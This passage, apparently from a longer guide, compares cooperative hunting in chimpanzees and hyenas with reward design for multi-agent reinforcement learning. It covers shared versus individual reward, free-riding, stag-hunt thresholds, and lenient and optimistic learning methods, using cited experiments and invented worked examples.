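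Observation alone can't show which row applies, because nobody assigns wild chimpanzees to hunt or to watch. Samuni and colleagues' analysis accounted for some animals being better at getting meat in general, but not for friendships between particular animals. Researchers would need to compare the same animal's success after hunting and after watching, at the same distance from the carcass and with the same owner. Until they do, the gap between 97% and 70% is an estimate of how differently hunters and bystanders fare, and it may overstate what a bystander would gain by joining.

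### The hunter that goes first

Giving hunters a share of the meat does not help much if no chimpanzee wants to start the hunt. Male colobus monkeys defend their group aggressively, and the first chimpanzee up the tree may have to face them alone. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that parties with two males hunted less than 5% of the time, while parties with ten males hunted about 40% of the time. If males decided independently, parties with ten would start a hunt at most 23% of the time.

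Gilby, Eberly and Wrangham found that two "impact" males at Kanyawara accounted for much of this pattern. Both hunted far more readily than the rest, and hunts were rare without them. Gilby, Machanda and colleagues then combined 70 years of data from three communities and identified five such males in two of them, Kanyawara and Gombe's Kasekela (*'Impact hunters' catalyse cooperative hunting in two wild chimpanzee communities*, 2015). These males attacked first more often than chance would predict. Gilby and colleagues argue that an early attack spreads the monkeys' defences thin, so others can catch prey "in the ensuing chaos" (ASU News, *Chaos or collaboration?*, 2015).

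An invented example shows how this changes the payoffs. Suppose each chimpanzee keeps what it catches, a monkey adds 10 to its payoff and hunting subtracts 1. A reluctant male that would succeed 5% of the time by attacking first has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so he waits. If an impact hunter has already scattered the defenders, he might succeed 20% of the time, which raises his expected payoff to 1. An impact hunter that succeeds 20% of the time even when he goes first also has an expected payoff of 1, so he gains by hunting whatever the others do. Because no hunter makes a sacrifice, Gilby and colleagues call this by-product mutualism.

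Hunting declined in Kasekela after one impact hunter died and in Kanyawara after another stopped hunting often. Those are only two events, and something else may have changed at the same time. The third community, Mitumba, had no impact hunters but still hunted, and did so more readily when more females were present.

Snoopy, the persistent young male at Taï, seems to have had the opposite effect, since other hunters began waiting for him to restart stalled chases. A strong hunter can encourage others by making it easier for them to catch something themselves, but he can also discourage them if he will probably succeed without their help and they can expect some of his meat.

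Both effects may occur at Kanyawara. A male was more likely to get meat when more males hunted, which gave him a reason to join. But in the largest parties, hunters and nonhunters were equally likely to get meat. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chimpanzees have top guns on hunts* (2008), a male's likelihood of hunting rose quickly with party size at first, then leveled off in large groups. Impact hunters could start a hunt, but they did not remove the incentive to let others do the work.

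### Hyenas and unequal shares

Spotted hyenas divide meat by rank. A high-ranking hyena can drive subordinates off a carcass, so a low-ranking hunter may get little or nothing from a kill it helped make. In the simulation by Jarvey and colleagues, agents choose between small prey worth 5 points and large prey that several hunt together. The researchers could make the shares more or less equal while keeping the average share the same.

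Jarvey and colleagues placed 3,600 agents on a grid, each with a unique rank. Every agent repeatedly played the hunting game in groups of five neighbours. It inherited five probabilities of joining a group hunt, one for each rank it might hold in its group, and reproduced after collecting 50 points. Offspring took the rank just below their parent's, as young hyenas do. The researchers ran each condition 200 times, for a million rounds.

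The large prey was worth an average of either 10 or 6 points to each participant. A parameter called tolerance, which took five values, set how evenly they divided it. At 1.0 all shares were equal, and at 0.64, the lowest value, each share was 64% of the next larger share. Group hunting was nearly universal at 1.0 and declined as tolerance fell.

At the higher payoff, the decline was mainly among subordinates. If all five agents hunt together at a tolerance of 0.64, they get about 20, 13, 8, 5.3 and 3.4 points from a successful hunt, from the highest rank to the lowest. A hunt for small prey is equally likely to succeed, so the lowest agent does better by leaving. The remaining four then have less to divide, and the fourth agent's share falls to 4.5, so it should leave too. The third then gets 6.0 and should stay. At the lower payoff, as the earlier calculation showed, even a pair can break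 up.

The top-ranked evolved agents hunted in groups much more than the rest, but those ranked second to fifth differed little from one another. Jarvey and colleagues suggest that a low-ranking agent sometimes benefits when others leave the group. If the third- and fourth-ranked agents hunt alone, the fifth becomes the third-ranked participant and gets 6.0 points instead of 3.4.

When the large prey was worth only 6 points per head and the division was very unequal, agents of every rank seldom hunted together. Even a top-ranked agent could expect almost nothing from large prey if nobody joined it, so it would have done better with a smaller share and willing partners. But agents could not offer partners a larger share, because Jarvey and colleagues fixed the tolerance in each run.

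Since agents that stayed out got none of the large prey, the model tests inequality among participants, not free-riding. But when a pair of real hyenas makes a kill in the Maasai Mara, an average of six or more others are there within ten minutes.

Suppose the large prey instead fed all five agents equally, including those that had gone after small prey and kept it. To join the group hunt, an agent must give up an average of 2.5 points from small prey. If it is the second hunter, it raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, but its own share of the large prey rises by only 1.9 points, even at the higher payoff. A third or later hunter gains only 1 point. Every agent therefore does better by hunting alone, although all five would average 5 points by hunting together and only 2.5 apart, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dividing the large prey only among participants removes that conflict,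 and with equal shares each agent gains by joining once one other has.

To apply this rule to trained agents that share a kill, a designer has to define participation. If an agent only has to be near the prey when it dies, it can qualify by following the hunters without helping. A test based on chasing would leave out an ambusher, and one based on capturing the prey would leave out the driver.

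## Choose between shared and individual reward

A designer can avoid having to define participation by paying whichever agent makes the catch, or by paying them all. But if all agents share the catch, the designer still has to decide who bears the cost of effort, which leaves three rules to choose from:

- **Individual reward** pays only the agent that makes the catch, and each agent bears its own effort cost. Agents may race one another for the catch, and a supporting role may earn nothing.
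- **Shared prey, private costs** divides the catch among all agents, but each still bears its own effort cost. Agents may idle and live off the others' work.
- **Common reward** gives every agent the same total, the catch minus everybody's effort. No agent gains by saving effort that the group needs, but the total hardly reflects what any one agent did, and some may become lazy.

Let the prey be worth *V*, let *N* agents be present, and let agent *i* spend *c*ᵢ on effort. After a successful hunt, agent *i* receives

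- individual reward: *V* − *c*ᵢ if it made the catch, and −*c*ᵢ if it did not;
- shared prey, private costs: *V*/*N* − *c*ᵢ;
- common reward: *V* − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_N).

The earlier joining condition, which multiplies the marginal gain by *V*/*N*, applies to shared prey with private costs. With common reward, the full *V* replaces *V*/*N*, so an agent gains by joining whenever its joining benefits the group. With individual reward, the agent's own chance of making the catch replaces the marginal gain. The agent joins if that chance times *V* exceeds its cost, even if a companion would otherwise have made the catch.

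Two experiments with simulated predators compared sharing with individual reward and seem to contradict each other.

### Sharing when effort is costly

In the 2021 workshop paper *Sharing is Not Needed*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues used the multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) algorithm to train groups of predators to hunt one prey around two obstacles. Each predator chooses its actions based on its own observations. During training, a separate network for each predator evaluates those actions using every predator's observations and a prediction of what the others will do next. The prey learns in the same way.

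A predator bites the prey by colliding with it, and one bite in five is fatal. Only kills bring a reward. Each predator loses reward in proportion to the force it exerts, however the group divides the reward for a kill.

A "selfish index", *s*, sets the division. An agent at distance *d*ᵢ from the kill receives a share proportional to

(*d*ᵢ + 1 − *k*)^(−*s*),

where *k* is the smallest possible distance between two agents. Take one predator at the minimum distance and another one unit farther away, so that the brackets equal 1 and 2. At *s* = 0 they get half each. At *s* = 1 the nearer one gets two thirds, and at *s* = 2 it gets 80%. The highest of the seven values tested was 10,000, at which the nearest predator takes everything. The index rewards being close at the right moment, which also decided who fed in John and colleagues' rope-pulling experiment with chimpanzees.

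Shared reward did worse than individual reward. In groups of six, kills rose steadily with the selfish index. The most selfish predators made more kills as the group grew, while equal sharers made no more in large groups than in small ones, and sometimes fewer. Even a small penalty for using force almost stopped the equal sharers from moving, and at a cost ratio of 0.01 they earned nothing. The most selfish predators still hunted well at the highest cost ratio tested.

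The joining condition predicts this for shared prey with private costs, because a larger group and a higher cost each make idling more attractive.

Zhao and colleagues also took predators that had learned to hunt well under individual reward and trained them for another 60,000 episodes with equal sharing. In the workshop paper, the predators' performance fell whether or not effort had a cost. In the team's fuller 2022 paper, it fell only when effort had a cost. The 2022 result is easier to explain. If effort has no cost and everyone gets an equal share, an agent can't raise its own reward without raising the others' too, so it gains nothing by free-riding. A drop at zero cost would have to come from the learning process, perhaps because each agent's reward had become a weaker guide to its own actions.

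The workshop paper concludes that coordinated hunting under shared reward is not a Nash equilibrium. The drop at high cost fits that conclusion but does not quite establish it, because all the predators kept learning at once. Freezing all but one of them and retraining that one would test it directly.

### Sharing when effort is free

The other experiment comes from *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024). One, two or three predators chased a single prey in a square arena. The predators accelerated at 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's rate. Each predator learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible action, and treated the other predators as part of its surroundings.

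A catch gave a reward of 1 to only the catcher under individual reward and to each predator under shared reward. A predator that left the arena lost 1. Running carried no penalty, and Tsutsui and colleagues list energy expenditure among the things their simulation left out.

Predators at least as fast as the prey caught it in about 99% of episodes even when alone, so a partner could add almost nothing. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone. When two of them hunted together, only the pair with shared reward beat the independence baseline. With three, groups beat it under either shared or individual reward.

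The pair on shared reward had also divided the work. The researchers mapped where each predator and the prey spent their time, then correlated each predator's map with the prey's. In the pair on individual reward, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78, because both predators ran after the prey. In the pair on shared reward, they were 0.65 and 0.01, because one predator chased while the other kept to a few places and cut off the prey's escape. The predator that stayed out of the chase was helping, since an idle partner would have left the pair with a lone hunter's success rate, and this pair did better than two independent hunters would.

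The predators also caught prey that behaved differently from the one they had trained against. When ten men steered the prey with a joystick, larger groups of predators again caught it more often and sooner.

The gap between shared and individual reward appears only with two predators. In reply to a reviewer, Tsutsui and colleagues attributed this to the small arena, where three predators could trap the prey against the edges and between their separate chases without sharing anything. They compared this to moray eels and groupers, which hunt together without sharing the catch. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than it looks. The experiment's ten random seeds varied the starting positions of the test hunts, so they do not show whether newly trained pairs would have the same gap. The success rate also counts hunts in which the prey left the arena, which the predators were not trained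 to make happen.

### A chaser and a blocker

The two experiments used the word "sharing" for different reward rules. Zhao and colleagues divided the reward for a kill among the predators and penalized each for its own effort. Tsutsui and colleagues gave every predator the full reward with no effort penalty, which is very nearly common reward.

Delay was the closest thing to a drawback in Tsutsui's arena. The predators discounted future reward by a tenth at every 0.1-second step, so a catch one second away was worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of an immediate catch. But when both predators receive the reward, a slow catch reduces its value as much for an idle predator as for its hard-working partner, so discounting gives neither a reason to idle.

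An invented example shows how much this matters. One agent always chases the prey, and the second can idle, chase too, or block the prey's escape. A lone chaser succeeds in 16% of hunts, two chasers in 30%, and a chaser with a blocker in 60%. The prey is worth 10, which the agents split equally under shared reward and the catcher keeps under individual reward. Two chasers are equally likely to make the catch, while a blocker makes one catch in ten. The table gives the second agent's expected reward.

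| Second agent | Success | Shared, free effort | Shared, effort costs 1 | Individual, free effort | Individual, effort costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 16% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chases | 30% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocks | 60% | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

If the pair shares the prey and effort is not penalized, an agent earns more by chasing than by idling. It therefore has an incentive to keep moving, and it earns still more if it happens to discover blocking. This matches Tsutsui's pair that shared the prey.

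If the pair shares the prey and effort subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, blocking is still the best choice, but an agent early in training does not yet know how to block. It can compare only idling, which earns 0.8, with chasing, which earns 0.5, so it learns to idle and may never discover blocking. In a group of six, even a skilled blocker would stop, because raising success from 16% to 60% adds only 0.44 × 10/6 = 0.73 to its reward, less than the 1 it loses to effort. This matches Zhao's equal sharers.

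Under individual reward, an idle agent gets nothing, so chasing beats idling at either cost. Blocking also earns less than chasing, so two agents that learn from their own rewards will both chase, as Tsutsui's pair did under individual reward.

How often the blocker makes the catch decides whether blocking can survive under individual reward. Each of two chasers catches the prey in 15% of hunts. If the blocker makes a fraction *q* of the pair's catches, it catches the prey in 0.6*q* of hunts, so blocking pays when

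0.6*q* > 0.15, or *q* > ¼.

Waiting in ambush may also take less effort than running. If blocking takes 0.4 units of effort and chasing takes 1, the blocker needs only 15% of the catches. At Etosha, the lionesses that lay in wait made slightly more of the captures than those that circled, so they would have benefited from the role even if each had eaten only what she caught. At Taï, however, a chimpanzee that drives monkeys toward others depends on getting a share afterwards.

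This explanation for the different results is an inference from the experiments' designs. The experiments also differed in the learning algorithm, the obstacles and the chance that a bite would kill, and any of these could have contributed. Researchers could test the explanation by adding Zhao's penalty for force to Tsutsui's pairs of predators with shared reward. If the explanation is right, a high enough penalty should make at least one of the two predators stop hunting.

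The advantage of separate roles depends on the task as well as the reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies teams whose members divide their effort among several tasks. The team's reward is *U*(*T*₁, …, *T*_M), where *T*ⱼ is the score on task *j*, based on the effort each agent puts into it, and *U* combines the scores.

Suppose a team of two agents must chase and block, and its reward is the lower of its scores on the two tasks. If half an agent's effort earns half a point, two agents that split their time evenly score 1 on each task, as two specialists would. If half an agent's effort earns only a quarter of a point, perhaps because a blocker that leaves its post is of little use, two agents that split their time score 0.5 on each task, while two specialists still score 1. Common reward therefore gives the agents a reason to specialise only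 in the second case. A designer who sees agents behaving identically should check whether different roles would help before blaming the reward rule.

### When only the catcher earns anything

The four kinds of prey, which earlier produced four different games, produce much more similar ones under individual reward. The prey is again worth 10, and hunting subtracts 1 from an agent's reward. When two agents hunt together, each makes half the catches, so each has an expected reward of 5*h*₂ − 1. An agent that hunts while its partner idles has an expected reward of 10*h*₁ − 1, and an idle agent always gets 0.

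| Success alone, together | Both hunt | Hunts while the other idles | Idles | Game when the agents shared the prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | By-product mutualism |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Snowdrift game |
| 0.1, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In every row, an agent whose partner hunts does better by hunting too, so agents in the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma no longer gain by idling while their partner works. Hunting alone is still no better than idling when solo success is 10%, and it is worse below 10%. The second and fourth rows then become stag hunts, and individual reward gives neither agent a reason to start first.

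The rule can also draw in too many hunters. Suppose one agent catches the prey half the time and extra hunters make no difference. One hunter expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If a second joins, each expects 1.5, so the second agent gains even though the total falls from 4 to 3. Agents keep gaining by joining until there are four hunters, who expect 0.25 each and 1 in total. Effort logs would record four hard workers and no free-riders, even though the group would lose three quarters of what one hunter could have earned. Under common reward, the second agent would stay out because the lower total would reduce its own reward.

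Lee, Chae and colleagues studied what agents lose by supporting others in *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning*. They put 100 chasers and 50 targets in a round arena and rewarded only the chaser that made each catch. A direct chaser heads straight for the nearest target. A group chaser tries to form a ring around the target with any chasers that are closer to it, and backs away from the target if that helps surround it.

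Group chasers moved at a speed of 0.07, direct chasers at 0.072 to 0.098, and targets at 0.1. Group chasers were slower because the model included an assumed penalty for the mental effort of keeping track of companions. A population of only group chasers still caught more per head than a population of only direct chasers, even when the direct chasers were 40% faster.

When group chasers and direct chasers pursued the same target, the direct chasers caught more once their speed reached about 0.08. At a speed of 0.082, with one group chaser and two direct chasers after the same target, the group chaser scored 1.4 and each direct chaser 2.0, where 1 is an average chaser's catch. The group chaser, which surrounded the target, made about a quarter of the catches. Any of the three would have fallen to 1.2 by switching strategy, so this mixture is a Nash equilibrium. Lee and colleagues liken this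 situation to the game of Chicken, also called the snowdrift game.

The chasers could then copy one another. Whenever a chaser caught a target, every other chaser within a distance of 200 adopted its strategy, until the whole population used the same one. Group chasing took over more often than direct chasing as long as direct chasers moved no faster than 0.084. At speeds between 0.08 and 0.084, it did so even though direct chasers caught more when the two kinds hunted together. Groups made up mostly of group chasers caught the most, and chasers hunting other targets copied them.

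A designer can do something similar by copying successful agents, but the copies have to go to other teams. Lee and colleagues found that direct chasing wins more often when chasers copy only those pursuing the same target. Copying also reversed the outcome only within a narrow range of speeds.

### When helping never leads to a catch

Some supporting roles can never earn an individual reward. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied one such role in teams of four agents, all running the same small language model. Each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. The agents could message one another but did not have to.

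Teams trained on a common reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only if its own list was correct. An agent that sends its number improves the others' lists but not its own, like a blocker that never makes a catch. As training went on under individual reward, more agents read the incoming messages before sending anything, and many eventually stopped sending. Under common reward, in most teams each agent learned to broadcast its number once.

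Jha and colleagues charged the team for the amount of text it produced. If *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every agent received

*R* = *S* × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's text allowance used).

If one of the four agents writes nothing, it saves at most a quarter of the allowance, which is worth 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. But the team is then missing a number and gets zero, so an agent cannot gain by staying silent. The charge for text applies only after a success, because a team that was also charged after a failure could gain by giving up early.

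In a second task, the agents searched separate copies of the same maze, and the team succeeded as soon as one of them reached the exit. The researchers found no significant difference between common and individual reward. They explain that any agent can find the exit alone, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward. This explains why agents would read reports, but not why they would send them, since the sender uses text to help a rival. In this task, all the agents had first learned from demonstrations that included messages, so they may have kept a habit they would not have learned from individual reward.

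The contrast between 93% and 13% is large, but it comes from one training run per rule. It is still good evidence for the mechanism, because the agents grew more silent under individual reward, as we would expect from their payoffs.

### When each agent's work is easy to measure

Individual reward looks better when the designer can reward useful work instead of only the final catch. In *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*, Pais (2026) trained teams of five units to fight five opponents in a version of the video game StarCraft under two reward rules. One gave every agent the team's average reward. The other divided the same total in proportion to the damage each agent had done, so an agent could receive some reward without striking the final blow.

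Agents rewarded for their own damage won 48% of their battles, compared with 39% for those on shared reward. When Pais hid each agent's unit type from it, the win rates fell to 39% and 24%. These are averages over three training runs, and in the first comparison the runs varied by more than the gap between the averages. The individually rewarded agents also differed more from one another in the actions they chose. Pais describes no penalty for effort, so the weaker results under shared reward are probably due more to the poor information in a team average than to agents avoiding effort.

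Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, found a similar advantage for individual reward in simulated drones that inspect turbines on limited batteries. As the area and the number of drones grew, individually rewarded drones completed more missions in fewer steps than drones with a shared reward. The designer can see which drone worked on which turbine, so each drone's reward can depend on its own progress. Their "individual" reward was partly shared, because every drone also received a reward when the team finished all its tasks.

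Neither task gives an agent much opportunity to play a role like the blocker's. A StarCraft unit that draws enemy fire without doing damage would earn no reward under Pais's individual rule, and a team that depended on such a unit might do worse.

The exact reward rule matters even in a very simple hunt. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained two predators to chase two prey on a small grid where one predator could make a capture alone. Following Tsutsui and colleagues, they predicted that predators would coordinate more when slower than their prey. They found the opposite on a 5 × 5 grid. Compared with predators that moved at random, trained predators were most likely to catch prey together when predators and prey were equally fast, and least likely when the prey was faster.

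Predators could catch prey together without coordinating. In 21 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina, they approached the prey from opposite sides less often than random predators did. The pair clearly gained from hunting together in only two combinations. In this simulation, a predator gets a reward of 100 for being on the square where a capture happens, and two predators on that square get 100 each. They may have converged on the prey because arriving together earned both of them the reward, and neither earned anything extra for cutting off an escape.

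Atif and colleagues also tried giving each agent its team's total reward. With equal speeds, this lengthened hunts by 3.3 steps on the small grid but shortened them by 5 to 11 steps in most settings on an 8 × 8 grid. These figures can't show whether sharing helps predators, because the prey switched to team reward at the same time, and hunts may be shorter because the prey got worse at escaping. On the larger grid, the agents had also explored too little for their behaviour to be good evidence about any reward rule.

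### Mixing the rules

A designer can also pay part of the catch to the catcher and divide the rest equally. Let *m* be the fraction that all agents share, and return to the chaser and the blocker, with prey worth 10 and effort costing 1. To keep the sums simple, suppose the blocker never makes the catch. The second agent then expects

- 0.8*m* if it idles;
- 0.5 if it chases, whatever *m* is, because two equal chasers get equal amounts on average;
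- 3*m* − 1 if it blocks.

An agent gets more reward from blocking than from chasing when the pair shares more than half the catch, and more from chasing than from idling when the pair shares less than 62.5%. Between those limits, an agent that has not learned to block has a reason to chase, and one that discovers blocking has a reason to keep doing it. At *m* = 0.55, an agent gets 0.44 for idling, 0.5 for chasing and 0.65 for blocking.

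No such range exists for six agents. If the group succeeds 60% of the time, a blocker that never makes the catch has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10*m*/6 = *m*, and its effort subtracts 1. Even if the group shares everything, the blocker only breaks even, and it would do better to idle and take its share of what the others catch. Zhao and colleagues' results for six predators are limited but consistent with this, since none of the intermediate divisions did better than giving everything to the nearest predator.

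Common reward would still make blocking worthwhile in the group of six. If the blocker raises success from 16% to 60%, it adds 4.4 to the total that every agent receives and subtracts 1. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn their roles in training from one collective signal, with no estimate of what each agent contributed. Under common reward, however, the blocker's total also depends on the effort and luck of five other agents, so it may need a great many hunts to learn that its own blocking helped.

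## Help agents reach a joint hunt that pays only if others join

A group may never learn to hunt, even when no agent gains by idling beside a hunter, because the first agent to try hunts alone and loses. In a two-agent example, the agents split prey worth 10 equally, and each loses 2 in effort when it hunts. One agent alone never succeeds, and two together succeed in 60% of hunts. If both hunt, each gains 0.6 × 10/2 − 2 = 1 on average. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, and an idle agent gets 0 whatever its partner does, so the game is a stag hunt.

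If the partner hunts with probability *p*, an agent that hunts expects

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2,

which is above 0 only when *p* is more than two-thirds. Untrained agents act more or less at random. If each hunts half the time, hunting earns the other −0.5 on average, so both learn to hunt less, and that makes hunting even less rewarding. They end up idling although each could have had 1.

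The threshold rises with the number of agents a hunt needs. Suppose a hunt needs four agents, and the prey is large enough to keep each agent's payoffs the same. An agent that hunts still gets 1 if the other three also hunt and −2 if any of them does not. It now gains by hunting only if all three partners hunt more than two-thirds of the time. If they decide independently, each must hunt about 87% of the time, since 0.87³ is roughly 0.67. If each partner instead hunts at random with a 50% chance, all three hunt together only one time in eight.

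Exploration can also destroy a joint hunt that agents have already learned. Training usually makes each agent try a random action now and then. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of *n* agents explores with probability *ε*, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. At *ε* = 10%, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. In the four-agent hunt, suppose every agent has learned to hunt but still explores by staying home in 15% of rounds. An agent's three partners then all join the hunt 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so hunting loses on average and the agents start to unlearn it. If each stayed home in only 10% of rounds, all three partners would join 73% of the time and hunting would still pay. A designer who sees a joint hunt appear and then vanish should try less exploration before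 changing the reward.

### Averaging over a partner's mistakes

Agents can miss the best joint action even when they all receive the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
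|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents do best if they play A. But against a partner that chooses at random, the first agent averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. C is also best for the second agent, so both begin by playing C and get 5. The second agent then finds that B gets 6 against C and switches. The first agent then switches to B too, and both get 7. They stay there because an agent that tries A while its partner plays B gets −30. Claus and Boutilier's agents followed this sequence.

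Researchers call the problem *relative overgeneralization*. An agent undervalues an action that would be best if its partner responded well, because it averages over the partner's poor choices, including exploratory ones. In the two-agent hunt, the agent values hunting at −0.5 because its partner is absent half the time.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, note that in games with a common reward, the problem arises only if each agent has at least three actions. Suppose each agent has two actions, and both get *a* for the best joint action, *d* if both choose the other action, and *b* or *c* if they choose differently. Against a random partner, the first agent is misled if *c* + *d* > *a* + *b*, and the second if *b* + *d* > *a* + *c*. Adding the two conditions gives *d* > *a*, which is impossible because *a* is the highest reward,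 so at least one agent will favour the best action. The hunting example needs only two actions because the agents don't share a reward, so a failed attempt hurts only the agent that made it.

### Lenient and hysteretic learning

An agent could instead judge each action by the best result it has ever produced. In the climbing game, A would then be worth 11, and both agents would choose it. This works badly when results also depend on luck.

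In the two-agent hunt, an agent that hunts gets 3 after a catch and −2 after a failure. If its partner hunts half the time, it makes a catch in 30% of its hunts. It would get the same rewards equally often if its partner always hunted but the prey were harder, so that two agents caught it only 30% of the time. An agent that sees only its own rewards therefore can't tell the two situations apart. It should persist with the easier prey, because both agents will gain once the partner hunts regularly, but with the harder prey it loses an average of 0.5 per hunt even with a perfect partner.

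Ordinary Q-learning keeps a value *Q* for each action. After a reward *r*, it replaces *Q* with (1 − *α*)*Q* + *αr*, where *α* sets how fast the value changes. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, uses a smaller rate when *r* is below *Q*, so that bad results count for less. If the smaller rate is a tenth of *α*, the value of hunting settles at about 2 with either prey, although the true average is −0.5. The agent therefore keeps hunting both, which is right only for the easier prey.

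Lenient learning ignores most bad results at first and takes more account of them later, when partners have had time to improve. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature *T* that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent uses the action. A reward below *Q* changes the value with probability

1 − e^(−1/(*θT*)),

where the designer sets *θ*. With *θ* = 1, the agent takes account of 2% of bad results at the start and 39% after about 640 uses.

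Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on the climbing game, and again on a version with random rewards that had the same averages. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents found the best joint action.

| Method | Fixed rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 26% |
| Lenient learning | 100% | 90% |

Every method was tuned separately for each game, and the best *θ* was 10 million with fixed rewards but 10 with random ones. A designer who doesn't know how random the hunt's rewards are may have to try a wide range of values for *θ*.

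### Newer optimistic methods

Later researchers adapted this optimism to agents that use neural networks. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* had agents play the climbing game 25 times per episode, so they earn 275 if they always choose the best joint action and 175 if both always play B. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), agents using the same algorithm reached the best joint action with an optimistic update and settled on a worse one without it.

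Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave optimism a mathematical basis. In place of an action's average reward, their agents in effect use

(1/*β*) × log(average of e^(*βr*)),

which gives more weight to good results as *β* rises and approaches the ordinary average as *β* falls to zero. Take the two-agent hunt with a partner that hunts half the time, and treat a joint hunt as worth exactly 1 and a lone hunt as −2. With *β* = 1, hunting is worth 0.36 instead of −0.5, so the agent hunts. Any *β* above about 0.48 is enough. Like the other optimistic methods, though, this one also overvalues a hunt that occasionally succeeds by luck.

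Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a safe meeting point and a better one where a mismatch penalized both agents by 10. Ordinary learners mostly stayed at the safe point, while optimistic ones went to the better one. These agents had exact values for their actions. In a second test, two agents had to estimate the values from experience as they tilted a table to keep a ball centred. Optimistic agents scored 169.2 on average, hysteretic ones 167.9 and ordinary ones 167.1. With ten runs per method, the gap between optimistic and hysteretic agents could be due to chance, and ordinary agents did so well that the task hardly tests for relative overgeneralization.

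If the designer can use every agent's actions during training, a central network can learn which combinations work. QMIX, a common method that does this, computes the team's value from the agents' separate values in such a way that raising an agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then choose its own best action, but the method can't represent an action that is excellent with one response from teammates and terrible with the others. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a network that identifies joint actions that may be the best, and trained the team's value only on those.

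Huang and colleagues tested their method on a game where both agents get 8 if both play A, −12 if only one does, and 7.9 if both play C. The trained system correctly ranked joint play of A first. It valued every other combination between 7.90 and 7.98, which is far too high for those worth −12, but the error is harmless because agents need only the ranking to choose. Huang and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy if the added network learns the true values of joint actions, but that network would have little to learn from if agents almost never hunted together.

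These tests differ too much to show which method would work best in a hunt. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms fail to settle on its best joint action.

### Pay more for a catch made together

The designer can also change the reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two wolves to chase prey on a grid in a game called Wolfpack. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each receives more if both are there, which is meant to reflect that two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. A lone wolf can still capture the prey, so without a partner it misses only the bonus.

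When Leibo and colleagues increased the group bonus or enlarged the capture radius, more wolves were present at the average capture. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. Either they met first and then went after the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

The bonus can make waiting worthwhile. The wolves discounted future reward by 1% per step. If a joint capture gives each wolf twice the reward of a lone one, a wolf beside the prey gains by waiting as long as its partner will arrive within 69 steps. With five times the reward, the limit is 160 steps. This calculation covers only one capture and leaves out other prey the wolf could chase. The omission may matter, because wolves that discounted the future less hunted alone more often, although they should have been more willing to wait.

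The effect of the capture radius is harder to interpret. With a larger radius, a partner has less distance to cover, but more bystanders also count as hunters, so the number of wolves per capture could rise even if the wolves moved as before. This measure shows only whether wolves were close together at the end of the hunt, which they could be without adjusting to one another or sharing the work.

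Leibo and colleagues also worked out which game the wolves were playing. They took policies trained with a large bonus and radius as cooperators and policies trained with a small bonus and radius as defectors, paired them in every combination and averaged the rewards. They then checked for two motives to defect:

- **Fear:** an agent whose partner defects does worse by cooperating than by defecting too.
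- **Greed:** an agent whose partner cooperates does better by defecting.

The two-agent hunt at the start of this section involves fear, because an agent that hunts alone gets −2 when it could have idled for 0. It doesn't involve greed, since idling beside a hunter pays 0 and joining the hunt pays 1. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack produced stag hunts (fear only), snowdrift games (greed only) and prisoner's dilemmas (both). A designer can check trained agents for fear and greed in the same way. If there is only fear, the designer needs to get agents past the threshold, after which they will have a reason to keep hunting.

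The wolves' behavior depended on the size of their neural networks as well as on payoffs. Wolves with larger networks hunted together more often, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to joint hunting being harder to learn. To hunt jointly, a wolf has to act on its partner's position, which it can ignore when hunting alone.
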